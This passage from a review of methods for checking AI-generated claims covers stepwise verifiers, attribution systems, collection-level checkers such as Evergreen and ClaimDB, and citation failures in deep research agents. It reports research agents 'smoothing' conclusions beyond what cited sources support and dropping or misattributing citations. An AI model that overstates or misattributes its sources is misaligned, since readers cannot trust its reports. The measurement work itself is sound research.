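The rule is demanding, as an example invented by Cheng and colleagues shows. The example has three records: a hospital slip that lists a patient and the person accompanying them, a bank transfer marked "mom living expenses", and a message asking whether the user is coming home for New Year. Cheng and colleagues write that these jointly support the conclusion that the patient is the user's mother, but as described they don't, because "mom" could still mean the user's mother-in-law. A later step in the example mentions an explicit statement of kinship, but that statement might be enough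 on its own.

When closure fails, the assistant has to abstain or ask the user. Nobody yet knows how often that would happen, because Cheng and colleagues have not built or tested this part of their system. They also do not specify what kind of checker should judge the entailment.

### SAFE: checking each step

Closure tests a claim once it is complete. SAFE instead checks the reasoning while a model is still producing it:

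1. The generator, a language model, reads a question and ten passages and writes one step. The step either takes one fact from one passage or draws one conclusion from earlier steps.
2. A separate verifier checks whether the step is useful, and then whether the passages or earlier steps support it. The verifier is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 11,500 examples of good and bad steps.
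3. If the step fails, the verifier explains the error and gives an instruction for correcting it. The generator can try again up to three times.
4. If the step passes, the verifier suggests what to do next. The process continues until the generator gives an answer or has written ten steps.

The film question comes from one of Kwon and colleagues' tests. A model that checked its own work began with Withey's date of death, before establishing that he had directed either film, and later answered "Chester Withey" instead of naming a film. SAFE's verifier rejected the same first step, although the date was correct, and prompted the generator to identify the film's director first. The generator then reached the right answer.

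Kwon and colleagues tested five generators on 3,000 questions from three multi-hop benchmarks. They first removed questions for which they could not trace a supported path from the passages to the answer, such as those about Costa and Bacall. The removed questions made up 3% to 14% of the questions in the three test pools.

| Generator | No checking | Checks itself | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
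| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

SAFE's average gain over no checking was 8.8 percentage points. Llama was more accurate when it checked itself than with no checking, so the average gain falls to 7.3 points if SAFE is compared with whichever of those two worked better for each model. The other four models became less accurate when they checked themselves, which supports using a separate verifier.

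SAFE helped stronger models less. On 300 questions each, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 3.0 points (nine questions) and that of GPT-5.4 mini by 3.3 points (ten questions). On the hardest benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 80%. Today's best models may gain even less.

These figures measure correct final answers, which can come from bad reasoning. In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question, and three models still answered 44.9% of the questions correctly. The models must have relied on memory, guesses or clues in the remaining passages, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the passages entail it. When the verifier could write a search query and fetch three more passages, accuracy rose to 85.8%.

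### Who chooses the steps

Checking a small step is easier than checking a whole conclusion, but the system still has to choose which steps to take. Of the errors that SAFE's verifier detected, 64.1% were in this choice, mostly steps that repeated earlier ones or strayed from the question. The true share of such errors is hard to know because the verifier tests usefulness first and stops at the first error. It would label a step that was both off-topic and unsupported as only off-topic.

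A second experiment gives better evidence that choosing steps matters. Kwon and colleagues limited what the verifier could tell three of the generators:

| Verifier's feedback | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.0% |
| Explanation of the error only | 81.4% |
| Instruction for the next step only | 85.6% |
| Both | 86.0% |

Instructions alone achieved nearly the full gain, so the verifier is partly a planner. Its training data came from questions with short, known paths to an answer, but a conclusion such as "the policy failed because enforcement was weak" has no agreed path. SAFE also requires each step to be one relation between two things, such as a director and a film, and this kind of conclusion is hard to fit into that form.

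Stepwise checking therefore solves part of the problem, but the right steps still have to be chosen. SAFE's logical steps may use only earlier steps, not the passages, so a false fact that gets past the verifier carries through to the conclusion. A developer could catch such errors by using the steps to find the relevant passages, then testing the final claim against all of them together, as evidence closure requires. Neither group has tried this combination.

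Even a chain that passes both tests can be selective. Wei and colleagues warn that an answer with correct links to its sources may still omit evidence against it.

### One citation for several sources

News coverage of a drug recall shows why the omission matters. One article reports the company's statement that an impurity came from an outside solvent supplier. Another reports that US Food and Drug Administration investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A summary that attributed the impurity to the supplier and cited only the first article could pass an entailment check.

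The example comes from *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026), which describes a system for summarising several documents. The system collects claims from every source before it writes anything:

1. A language model extracts atomic claims from each document, with a verbatim quotation for each. Code finds the quotation's position and drops the claim if there is no close match.
2. Software groups claims that state the same fact and marks groups that contradict each other.
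3. A language model writes the summary from selected groups and ends each sentence with their numbers.
4. A checker tests whether the cited spans entail the whole sentence, and then tests each fact in it separately. The first test can catch an unsupported "because", and the second an unsupported extra detail.

Three of the articles state in different words that the recall was Class I, the most serious kind. The system puts these statements in one group, so a single citation leads to all three. Each span in a group should support the claim by itself, but a sentence that cites two groups may need evidence from both.

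A claim becomes less certain when it depends on several uncertain premises all being true, while alternative sources can make it more certain. If three independent sources were each 95% reliable, all three would be wrong once in 8,000 cases. If all three had copied the same press release, the second and third would add no evidence.

Grouping also requires care, because software that compares sentences by topic rates reports of "30 killed" and "47 killed" as similar. Guan merges two claims only if each entails the other. Without this test, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%.

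Guan tested the system on 450 statements that people had traced to at least two documents. It found 64% of the supporting sources, and 75% of the sources it cited were correct. An earlier method that selects spans before writing found 38% of the supporting sources, and 61% of the sources it cited were correct. Adding the second-best document to every citation would have found 57% of the sources, but only 55% of the citations would have been correct.

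On 245 news stories with differing accounts, the system reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the earlier method and 18% for a language model that summarised the articles directly. Each of the system's summaries cost about eight times as much as a direct one.

It did make checking by hand faster. Three annotators took an average of 9 seconds to check a claim against its cited spans, compared with 31 seconds for the direct summaries, which cited whole passages. They judged 89% of the system's claims fully supported, compared with 68% of those in the direct summaries. Guan guarantees that every sentence leads to a real span, but not that the span supports it. The extraction model can misread a quotation, for instance, or replace a pronoun with the wrong name.

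## Evergreen and ClaimDB: claims about a whole collection of records

Some claims depend on every record in a collection, not just a few passages that a checker can combine. An AI summary of a restaurant's reviews might include claims that most customers were happy, that one branch has the best service, or that no review mentions vegan options. One glowing review is an example of a happy customer, but it doesn't show that most customers were happy. A checker can't cite a passage to support the claim about vegan options, because the claim is that no review mentions them.

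How much evidence a claim needs depends on its form and on whether it is true:

| Claim about n reviews | Reviews that prove it if true | Reviews that refute it if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad | One | All n |
| No review mentions vegan options | All n | One |
| Most reviews are positive | Just over half | At least half |
| At least five customers complained | Five | All but four |
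| Branch A has the best service | Enough from every branch to compare them | Enough from A and one better branch |

An entailment checker that reads one passage at a time can therefore confirm a "some" claim and refute a "none" claim, but it cannot refute a "some" claim or confirm a "none" claim.

### Turning a claim into a query

*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for claims about a whole collection of records. The work comes from Brown University and Snowflake, a data company whose customers use language models to summarise tables of reviews and support conversations. One example uses 1,813 reviews of 62 locations in Missouri to check the claim that all McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service.

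1. *Split.* A language model splits the summary into self-contained claims.
2. *Translate.* A model turns the claim into a query, a short program built from a few fixed operations such as filtering, grouping, counting and ranking.
3. *Judge.* A model reads each review and answers one narrow question: does it complain about poor service?
4. *Combine.* Code groups the answers by location, counts the complaints at each, and tests whether every count is at least two.
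5. *Explain.* Evergreen returns the verdict with the reviews that justify it. If the claim is true, these are two complaints from each location, or 124 reviews. If it is false, they are the reviews of the first location that falls short.

The query needs exact meanings for vague words, which Lee and colleagues supplied as hints. For example, a "common" criticism is one that at least 10% of reviews make. Rankings also need a rule for ties. Evergreen gives tied branches the same rank and does not skip the next rank, so branches that score 90, 90 and 80 rank first, first and second. A claim that the branch with 80 ranks second would pass, although two branches scored higher.

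Lee and colleagues reviewed every query the model wrote for their test and found each one equivalent to a query written by hand. They found no misread questions like those in VeriFin, though the hints had removed some of the ambiguity.

The explanation is least useful for a true "none" claim. To justify the claim that no review mentions vegan options, Evergreen would have to return all 1,609 reviews of the restaurant, each labelled as not mentioning them, and few readers would check them all. If the claim were false, one review that mentions vegan options would disprove it, and a reader could check that review in seconds.

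### Reading fewer records

Nearly all the cost comes from asking a model about each record, so Evergreen tries to ask about fewer of them. Lee and colleagues measured the savings with Claude Haiku 4.5 by turning off one shortcut at a time:

- **Early stopping** ends the search once the remaining records cannot change the verdict. Without it, and the sorting and sampling that depend on it, checks cost 9.5 times as much.
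- **Relevance sorting** puts likely matches first, which helps when a few matches are enough. It cut costs by a factor of 1.8.
- **Sampling** judges records in random order and stops when an estimate is precise enough. It saved a factor of about three.
- **Combined prompts** ask a model two questions about a record in one call, and also saved a factor of about three.
- **Caching** reuses answers when several claims ask the same question about the same records, and halved the cost of those claims.

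A sixth shortcut, which discards records that look irrelevant, removed so few that it saved almost nothing.

With all the shortcuts on, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 90% of the relevant records when filtering, down from 97%. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the sixth shortcut, but they found that it kept more than 99% of relevant records, so combined prompts are a more likely cause.

Sampling also needs care because the checker looks at its estimate repeatedly. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance, and checking it after every record gives it many chances to be wrong. Evergreen instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals [Lₛ, Uₛ], one for each number s of records read. If μ is the true share of matching records, then

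P(Lₛ ≤ μ ≤ Uₛ for every s) ≥ 0.95

The checker can therefore stop as soon as the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. For "most reviews are positive", it stops when Lₛ rises above 0.5.

When a summary says "all" or "none", sampling tests a weaker claim. Evergreen accepts "no review mentions vegan options" once there is enough statistical confidence that at least 95% of the reviews don't mention them. If only one of the 1,609 reviews did, a random sample of 100 would miss it 94% of the time. When the sample contains no mention, an accurate verdict would be "none found in 100 reviews".

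In the test, however, sampling made Haiku more accurate on this claim, which was true. When Haiku read every review, it wrongly found a mention of vegan options and rejected the claim. Reading fewer reviews gave it fewer chances to make that mistake.

### Accuracy and cost

The test has 32 claims, half of them unsupported, about three sets of restaurant reviews and three sets of customer support conversations. Lee and colleagues compared Evergreen with a judge that reads as many records as fit in its prompt, an agent that searches for relevant records, and a recursive language model, which writes Python code and can pass records to a second model. The table gives the best version of each alternative. F1 here measures how well a system detects unsupported claims.

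| System | Model | F1 | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | 78% | $0.95 |
| Search agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 75% | $2.84 |
| Recursive model | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 84% | $1.29 |
| Evergreen, no shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 94% | $15.88 |
| Evergreen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 94% | $5.05 |
| Evergreen | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.88 | 88% | $1.01 |
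| Evergreen | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | 86% | $0.18 |

With Opus, Evergreen caught all 16 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected two of the 16 supported ones. The judge failed when the decisive review did not fit in its prompt. The search agent found relevant records but estimated totals from the ones it had read.

Evergreen with Qwen3-VL matched or beat the recursive model at a seventh of the cost, but the difference in accuracy was less than one claim. An earlier version of the test, from April 2026, had only 16 claims, and Lee and colleagues reported a perfect score on them with Opus.

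The answer key also favours Evergreen, because it was made with Evergreen queries. Nobody could read thousands of records for every claim, so Lee and colleagues ran hand-written queries without shortcuts and had three stronger models vote on each record. A person agreed with 102 of 104 sampled votes, but even a small error rate matters when a claim gives an exact count. One claim labelled true is that 776 Uber customers complained about driver behaviour. If 2% of the labels on the 2,687 Uber conversations were wrong, that would be about 50 errors, and the true number could easily differ from 776.

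### Exact counting of inexact judgements

Lee and colleagues write that Evergreen's only source of error is mislabelled records, because the counting is exact or statistically sound. An invented example shows how much mislabelling can matter. Of 200 reviews, 104 mention delays, so the claim "more than half of the reviews mention delays" is true. A model judges each review and is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, independently. It correctly labels about 98.8 of the 104 reviews that mention delays and wrongly labels about 4.8 of the other 96:

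104 × 0.95 + 96 × 0.05 = 103.6

The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. The code rejects the claim if it counts 100 or fewer, so the verdict is wrong about 16% of the time even though the code always adds correctly.

An error rate of 5% is realistic. Opus's labels matched the answer key 94% of the time in Evergreen's test, and in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026), annotators revised about 10% of a model's proposed labels. At a 10% error rate, the claim about delays would fail 26% of the time.

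The same error rate has very different effects on different claims:

- If 130 reviews mentioned delays, the expected count would be 127, and "more than half" would almost never fail.
- "Exactly 104 reviews mention delays" would pass only about 13% of the time, although it is true.
- If no review mentioned delays, the claim "none" would pass about once in 28,500 runs, because a single false match refutes it. To pass 95% of the time, the model could wrongly flag only about one review in 3,900.

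False "some" claims are just as easy to misjudge. In the April test, several weaker models accepted the claim that some reviewers enjoyed the bacon fries, because a review had praised bacon and fries separately.

If the error rates are known, code can correct the count. Let h be the share of matching records that the model labels correctly, a the share of other records that it wrongly labels as matches, and θ the true share of matches. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for human reviewers, and it applies equally to a model. The expected observed share r, and the correction, are

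r = hθ + a(1 − θ), so θ = (r − a) / (h − a)

The correction matters most for rare events. If only four of the 200 reviews mentioned delays, the expected count would be 13.6, and a check of "fewer than ten" would wrongly fail more than 90% of the time. The formula turns 13.6 back into four. It would not change any verdict on "more than half", because when the error rates are equal, an observed half stays at half.

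Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models decide which grants to US universities were for research, based on the purposes written on tax forms. All three disagreed with the human reference on 3.8% of a sample of texts, and a vote among them cannot correct those cases. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 0.2%.

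Shared errors can also push a count in one direction. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many records meet a criterion by predicting a language model's verdicts from a faster classifier's scores. Its predictions were nearly unbiased per record when averaged over many criteria, but its counts were still about 15% too high in aggregate. Similarly, a model that is 95% accurate overall might count every mention of slow service as a delay, and reading more reviews would not correct this error.

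When records carry different weights, a single label can decide the result. One of Koomullil's texts is just the word "Education", which appears on 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Every reader, human or machine, labelled it as not research. If a reader had labelled it as research, that reader's total for research grants would have roughly doubled, since the best estimate is about $13.5 billion.

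People can reduce these errors by checking a sample. Koomullil used 651 texts that three people had labeled to correct eight machine-based estimates, which ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. The corrected estimates were within $0.4 billion of one another. But the three people agreed on only 77% of the texts, and the estimate shifted by $3.9 billion depending on whose labels Koomullil used.

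Such a check is therefore not deterministic as a whole, even though its last step is. The counting code gives the same verdict for the same 200 labels, but another model, or the same model on another run, may produce different labels. Caching the labels makes the verdict repeatable but not more accurate. A system should save the labels so that people can check a sample, and show the count beside the verdict, since a verdict based on 101 of 200 deserves less confidence than one based on 130.

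The checker should also abstain near the threshold. Suppose it accepts "more than half" only at 107 or more and rejects it only at 94 or fewer, about two standard deviations either side of 100. It would then wrongly reject the claim about delays less than 1% of the time, but leave it unresolved about 82% of the time.

### ClaimDB: when the records are already data

If the values are already in database columns, a model doesn't need to judge each record. Code can count or rank millions of rows exactly, and the uncertain step is writing the right query. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. The average claim comes with 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once.

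They built the claims from BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions with database queries that answer them:

1. They kept queries that combine many records, for instance by averaging, sorting or joining at least three tables, and that return no more than ten rows.
2. They ran each query to get the answer.
3. GPT-5 wrote claims that the answer supports or contradicts, and others that the database cannot settle.
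4. Three models from other companies reviewed the claims, and one objection was enough to remove a claim. This removed about 14%.

One question is which California cities have the lowest enrolment in grades 1 to 12, and the answer lists five, including Hyampom and Pinecrest. The supported claim lists the same five cities but describes the figure as "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten. The answer does not strictly establish that claim, so the published example has a small mismatch of the kind NumTrace checks for.

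Theologitis and colleagues gave 30 models a tool for running queries and tested them on about 1,000 claims, a third of each kind, so guessing would score 33%. Seventeen models scored below 55%. GPT-5 mini did best, and it scored only 36.7% without the database, so it had not memorised the answers. All the models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2025 or earlier. Today's best models would probably do much better.

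Broken code caused only a minority of the leading models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged about a fifth of the claims, even though 99% of its queries ran successfully.

### Claims that the data cannot settle

ClaimDB has three kinds of unanswerable claim. Some are about things the database does not record, such as whether most families in Hyampom choose homeschooling. Some are opinions, such as which city has the most nurturing schools. Others are speculation, such as what would have happened if Pinecrest had opened a new campus.

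| Model | Overall accuracy | Unanswerable claims recognised | "Not enough information" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68.2% | 98.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 86.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 94.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 10.7% | 67.9% |

The strongest models rarely abstained on claims that the data could settle, but they gave a definite verdict on a quarter to a third of the claims that it could not. More than half of Qwen3 8B's abstentions were on claims that the data could settle. Qwen3 8B also identified the most unanswerable claims, so a developer who compared models on that measure alone would choose it, even though it was wrong on nearly half the test.

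GPT-5 mini's other errors suggest that it sometimes mistook a lack of support for a refutation. It recognised 95.2% of the contradicted claims, but 28.7% of the claims it called contradicted were supported or unanswerable.

Whether missing data refutes a claim depends on what the database is supposed to contain. If a table lists every school in California and has none in a certain town, it supports the claim that the town has no school. But if the database has no column for homeschooling, the lack of homeschooling data doesn't support any claim about it. A checker therefore needs a record of what each collection covers, including its dates and known gaps, before it can accept a claim that something is absent. ClaimDB does not test the harder case in which the right column exists but some rows are missing.

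Errors in BIRD's queries also limit what ClaimDB can measure. ClaimDB's test claims come from BIRD's development questions, and an audit of those questions, *SALUS* (2026), lists 134 incorrect queries. One question asks for the accounts of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary, but the query returns only one account although several tie. The models that reviewed ClaimDB's claims would not catch this error, because they compared each claim with the query's answer and did not check that answer against the database.

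## Deep research reports: where claims lose their sources

Evergreen and ClaimDB check claims against a known collection of records, but a deep research system first has to find its evidence. It searches the web many times, reads some of the results and writes a long report with citations. Several AI agents usually share this work, each with its own task and inputs, and pass text to one another. They may rewrite a claim three or four times before a reader sees it, and any rewrite can change the claim or separate it from its source.

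### From web page to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three divide the work in roughly the same way:

1. A *searcher* reduces web pages to snippets copied word for word, short summaries, or both.
2. A *researcher* reads the search results for one part of the question and writes notes.
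3. An *orchestrator* directs the others and assembles the final report. In MS-Agent, a separate *reporter* drafts the chapters first.

A claim can lose its link to its source at each step. AI-Q's search service, for example, writes one summary of the top three results without recording which sentence came from which page. One of AI-Q's researchers wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents the researcher had read but not cited.

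The orchestrator can also drop a correct citation. In one note, a researcher wrote that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, and cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator kept the claim but left out the citation. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cite an internal note by its code, such as 02e74b, which means nothing to a reader.

A log of each agent's actions is not enough to restore these links. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such logs often leave out which sources support each claim and how. A log might show that the system opened the Berkshire letter, but not which sentences of the report depend on it.

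A developer could instead pass a source record along with each claim. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by sending claims through five small models in a row, each summarising the claim for the next. The models passed on only text in one version of the test, and added the claim's support status, source, evidence and history in the other.

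| Claims with the same meaning after five stages | Text only | With a source record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at every stage | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The record may explain only part of the improvement. Models in the second version had to return the claim in a separate field, which probably encouraged them to copy it. The test also used only claims that lacked sufficient evidence, so the claims the record kept intact were still unsupported.

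### Checking the citations in a finished report

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested reports from 14 models. Their code parses a report's formatting to extract the citations, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. Each pair then goes through three checks:

- **Link:** code tries to open the cited page.
- **Relevance:** a language model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
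- **Factual support:** a language model judges whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

The table shows seven of the 11 proprietary models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
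| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Invented references, which are common when models cite from memory, were a minor problem here. A reader who clicks on a few links will nearly always find real pages on the right topic, and may wrongly conclude that the pages support the claims. The three open models did worse, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

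Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but the published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, can't result from 130 questions and could result from 30. Each model's score may therefore be based on about 30 questions, too few to rank models with similar scores.

### Supported claims that fail the check

The method can also reject claims that have good sources. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the code assigns it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation. It then checks each sentence against each of its citations separately.

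Suppose a report says, "The Leeds trial enrolled 412 patients. The York trial was smaller, with 380." Two citations follow, one to each trial's own report. The code makes four pairs:

| Sentence | Leeds report | York report |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds enrolled 412 | Pass | Fail |
| York was smaller, with 380 | Fail | Fail |

The second sentence fails twice because neither report gives both figures. Only one pair in four passes, although the two reports together support everything in the passage. Onweller and colleagues chose the rule because models often put one citation after several related sentences, and it works well in those cases. But the rule can't distinguish an invented claim from a true one that cites the wrong page.

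In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by comparing chatbots' claims with every page the chatbots had retrieved. Only 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation right after them. Many others had support in a citation elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in a page the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page, and these were the least accurate. People agreed with the automated support judgements 93% of the time.

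Many citations therefore fail because the report lost the link between a claim and its source, not because the system invented the claim. A system that saved its retrieved pages could repair some of these citations. A checker could try the cited page first, then search the other saved pages, and record the two results separately. For important claims, the checker in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, similarly starts with the cited pages and runs a limited web search if those are not enough.

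The judging model is another source of uncertainty. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements, but they do not report how often its judgements matched people's. The model also gives a claim the same score whether the page contradicts the claim, the page doesn't mention it or the judgement is uncertain. An earlier framework called FACT produced much higher figures. Rao and colleagues report that it measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The models and questions differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules.

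### Longer searches

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
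| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for models to match facts to their sources.

The decline looks real for GPT-5.4, but its size is uncertain. The tables give no sample sizes, and some percentages would fit very small samples. For instance, 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 95%. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the decline. A model that reads more pages can combine more of them in one sentence, and such a sentence fails when the checker compares it with one page at a time.

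Another possible cause is that the model writing the report gets less text from each source as the number of sources grows. When Chaganti gave a 4-billion-parameter model 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of 400, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. With papers known to be the right ones, it rose from 37% to 58%. If larger models behave similarly, a developer could keep the long search and give the writing model longer excerpts.

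### Results on newer models

More recent tests use different measures, so they don't show whether the rates in Onweller and colleagues' study have improved. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looked for "smoothing", where a conclusion is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. In one example, a report concluded that one approach to generating images was more promising than another. A paper it cited found that people preferred images from a model using the first approach, but in the same paper's results table, that model scored lower on an automatic test.

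For each conclusion, one agent collects supporting evidence from all the report's cited documents and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across four sets of questions, the share scoring 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading, was:

- 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol
- 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna
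- 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5
- 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5
- 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research

These are not rates of unsupported claims in general, because the test covers only a report's main conclusions.

Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so it must often have relied on search snippets. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading full documents can reduce smoothing, but Luna still did better than most of the other systems. Within a given system, reports that cited more documents were no more smoothed than others. This is weak evidence against the idea that more sources always make a report less faithful, although the number of cited documents is not the same as the number of tool calls.

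Deep research agents also still have trouble extracting numbers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 searched for published measurements of calcium binding. Neither invented a citation, but the values they extracted were only 37% and 40% accurate.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

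An error in the final report gives a developer little idea of which agent to fix. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's sentences with what that agent received. A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgements in this order:

1. Find the exact passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. Set aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **reliance on uncited input**.
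3. Look for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is a **missing citation**, as with the Berkshire letter.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these are not enough, the sentence has **incomplete citations**, as with PwC's 0.5%.

A sentence that passes all four steps is correct relative to its inputs. For a copied snippet, the only test is whether the full page supports it. A snippet can fail if it left out necessary context.

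To validate the method, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the human labels for 76% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The kappa between the two people was 0.71, so the task isn't easy for humans either. Because the method disagreed with the human labels on about one sentence in four, small differences between agents mean little.

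Hirsch and colleagues then sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 questions. The table shows the share with an error:

| Agent's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
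| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made few errors. MS-Agent's searcher summarises each page separately and had an error rate below 1%, even though it runs on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system. AI-Q's search summaries combine several pages, and most of their sampled sentences had errors. The comparison somewhat favors MS-Agent because it passes on very short pages unchanged. A summary of one page also can't cite the wrong page, because its source is fixed.

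The type of error also depends on the model. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, and most errors at each stage were hallucinations. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator, whose errors mostly involved citations.

### What a local check misses

Checking a sentence against a few pages of notes is much easier than checking it against hundreds of full web pages, and it also identifies the agent responsible for an error. But this local check assumes that the notes are right, so an agent that repeats a mistake already in the notes will pass.

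In an AI-Q report about the US Space Force, the searcher's summary stated that a new office would put its tracking data into shared databases, a claim that did not appear in any of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and cited the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's notes accurately and kept the citations. Both later agents passed their local checks, but the final report falsely attributed the claim to those articles, with working links.

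Small changes in meaning can also add up. A source might report that most patients who withdrew from a trial cited travel. One agent could write that travel was the main reason for withdrawals, the next that patients left because of travel, and the last that travel problems undermined the trial. A lenient judge might accept each change, but the source doesn't support the last version.

Hirsch and colleagues find inherited errors by working backwards from the final report. They first identify the sentences that their citations don't support. For each one, they test the orchestrator. If it passes, they test the agent that wrote the passage the orchestrator relied on, and continue back until they find an error or reach a web page. Citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations support, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers attributed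 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator.

These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role. The trace works backward from the end and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the trace would count only the orchestrator's error.

The trace also needs a complete record of what every agent received and wrote, and separate code to read each system's logs. An outsider who has only the finished report from a commercial service can't run it. Even with full logs, the trace starts from what the report contains, so it misses evidence that the searcher found and a later agent left out.

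### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on the error rates, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original snippets from the pages they cited. The other added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
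| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both raised recall by about five percentage points and left the quality score almost unchanged. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a five-point difference could easily be chance if the runs were independent. All three versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a clearer result.

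The instruction reduced missing citations from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations and reliance on uncited input made up a larger share. The orchestrator may have become better at including a citation than at including all the right ones.

Replacing the notes with snippets removes a rewriting step, so it is more likely to prevent errors that begin with the researcher. But the orchestrator must then do more of the combining itself.

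### When experts make the mistakes

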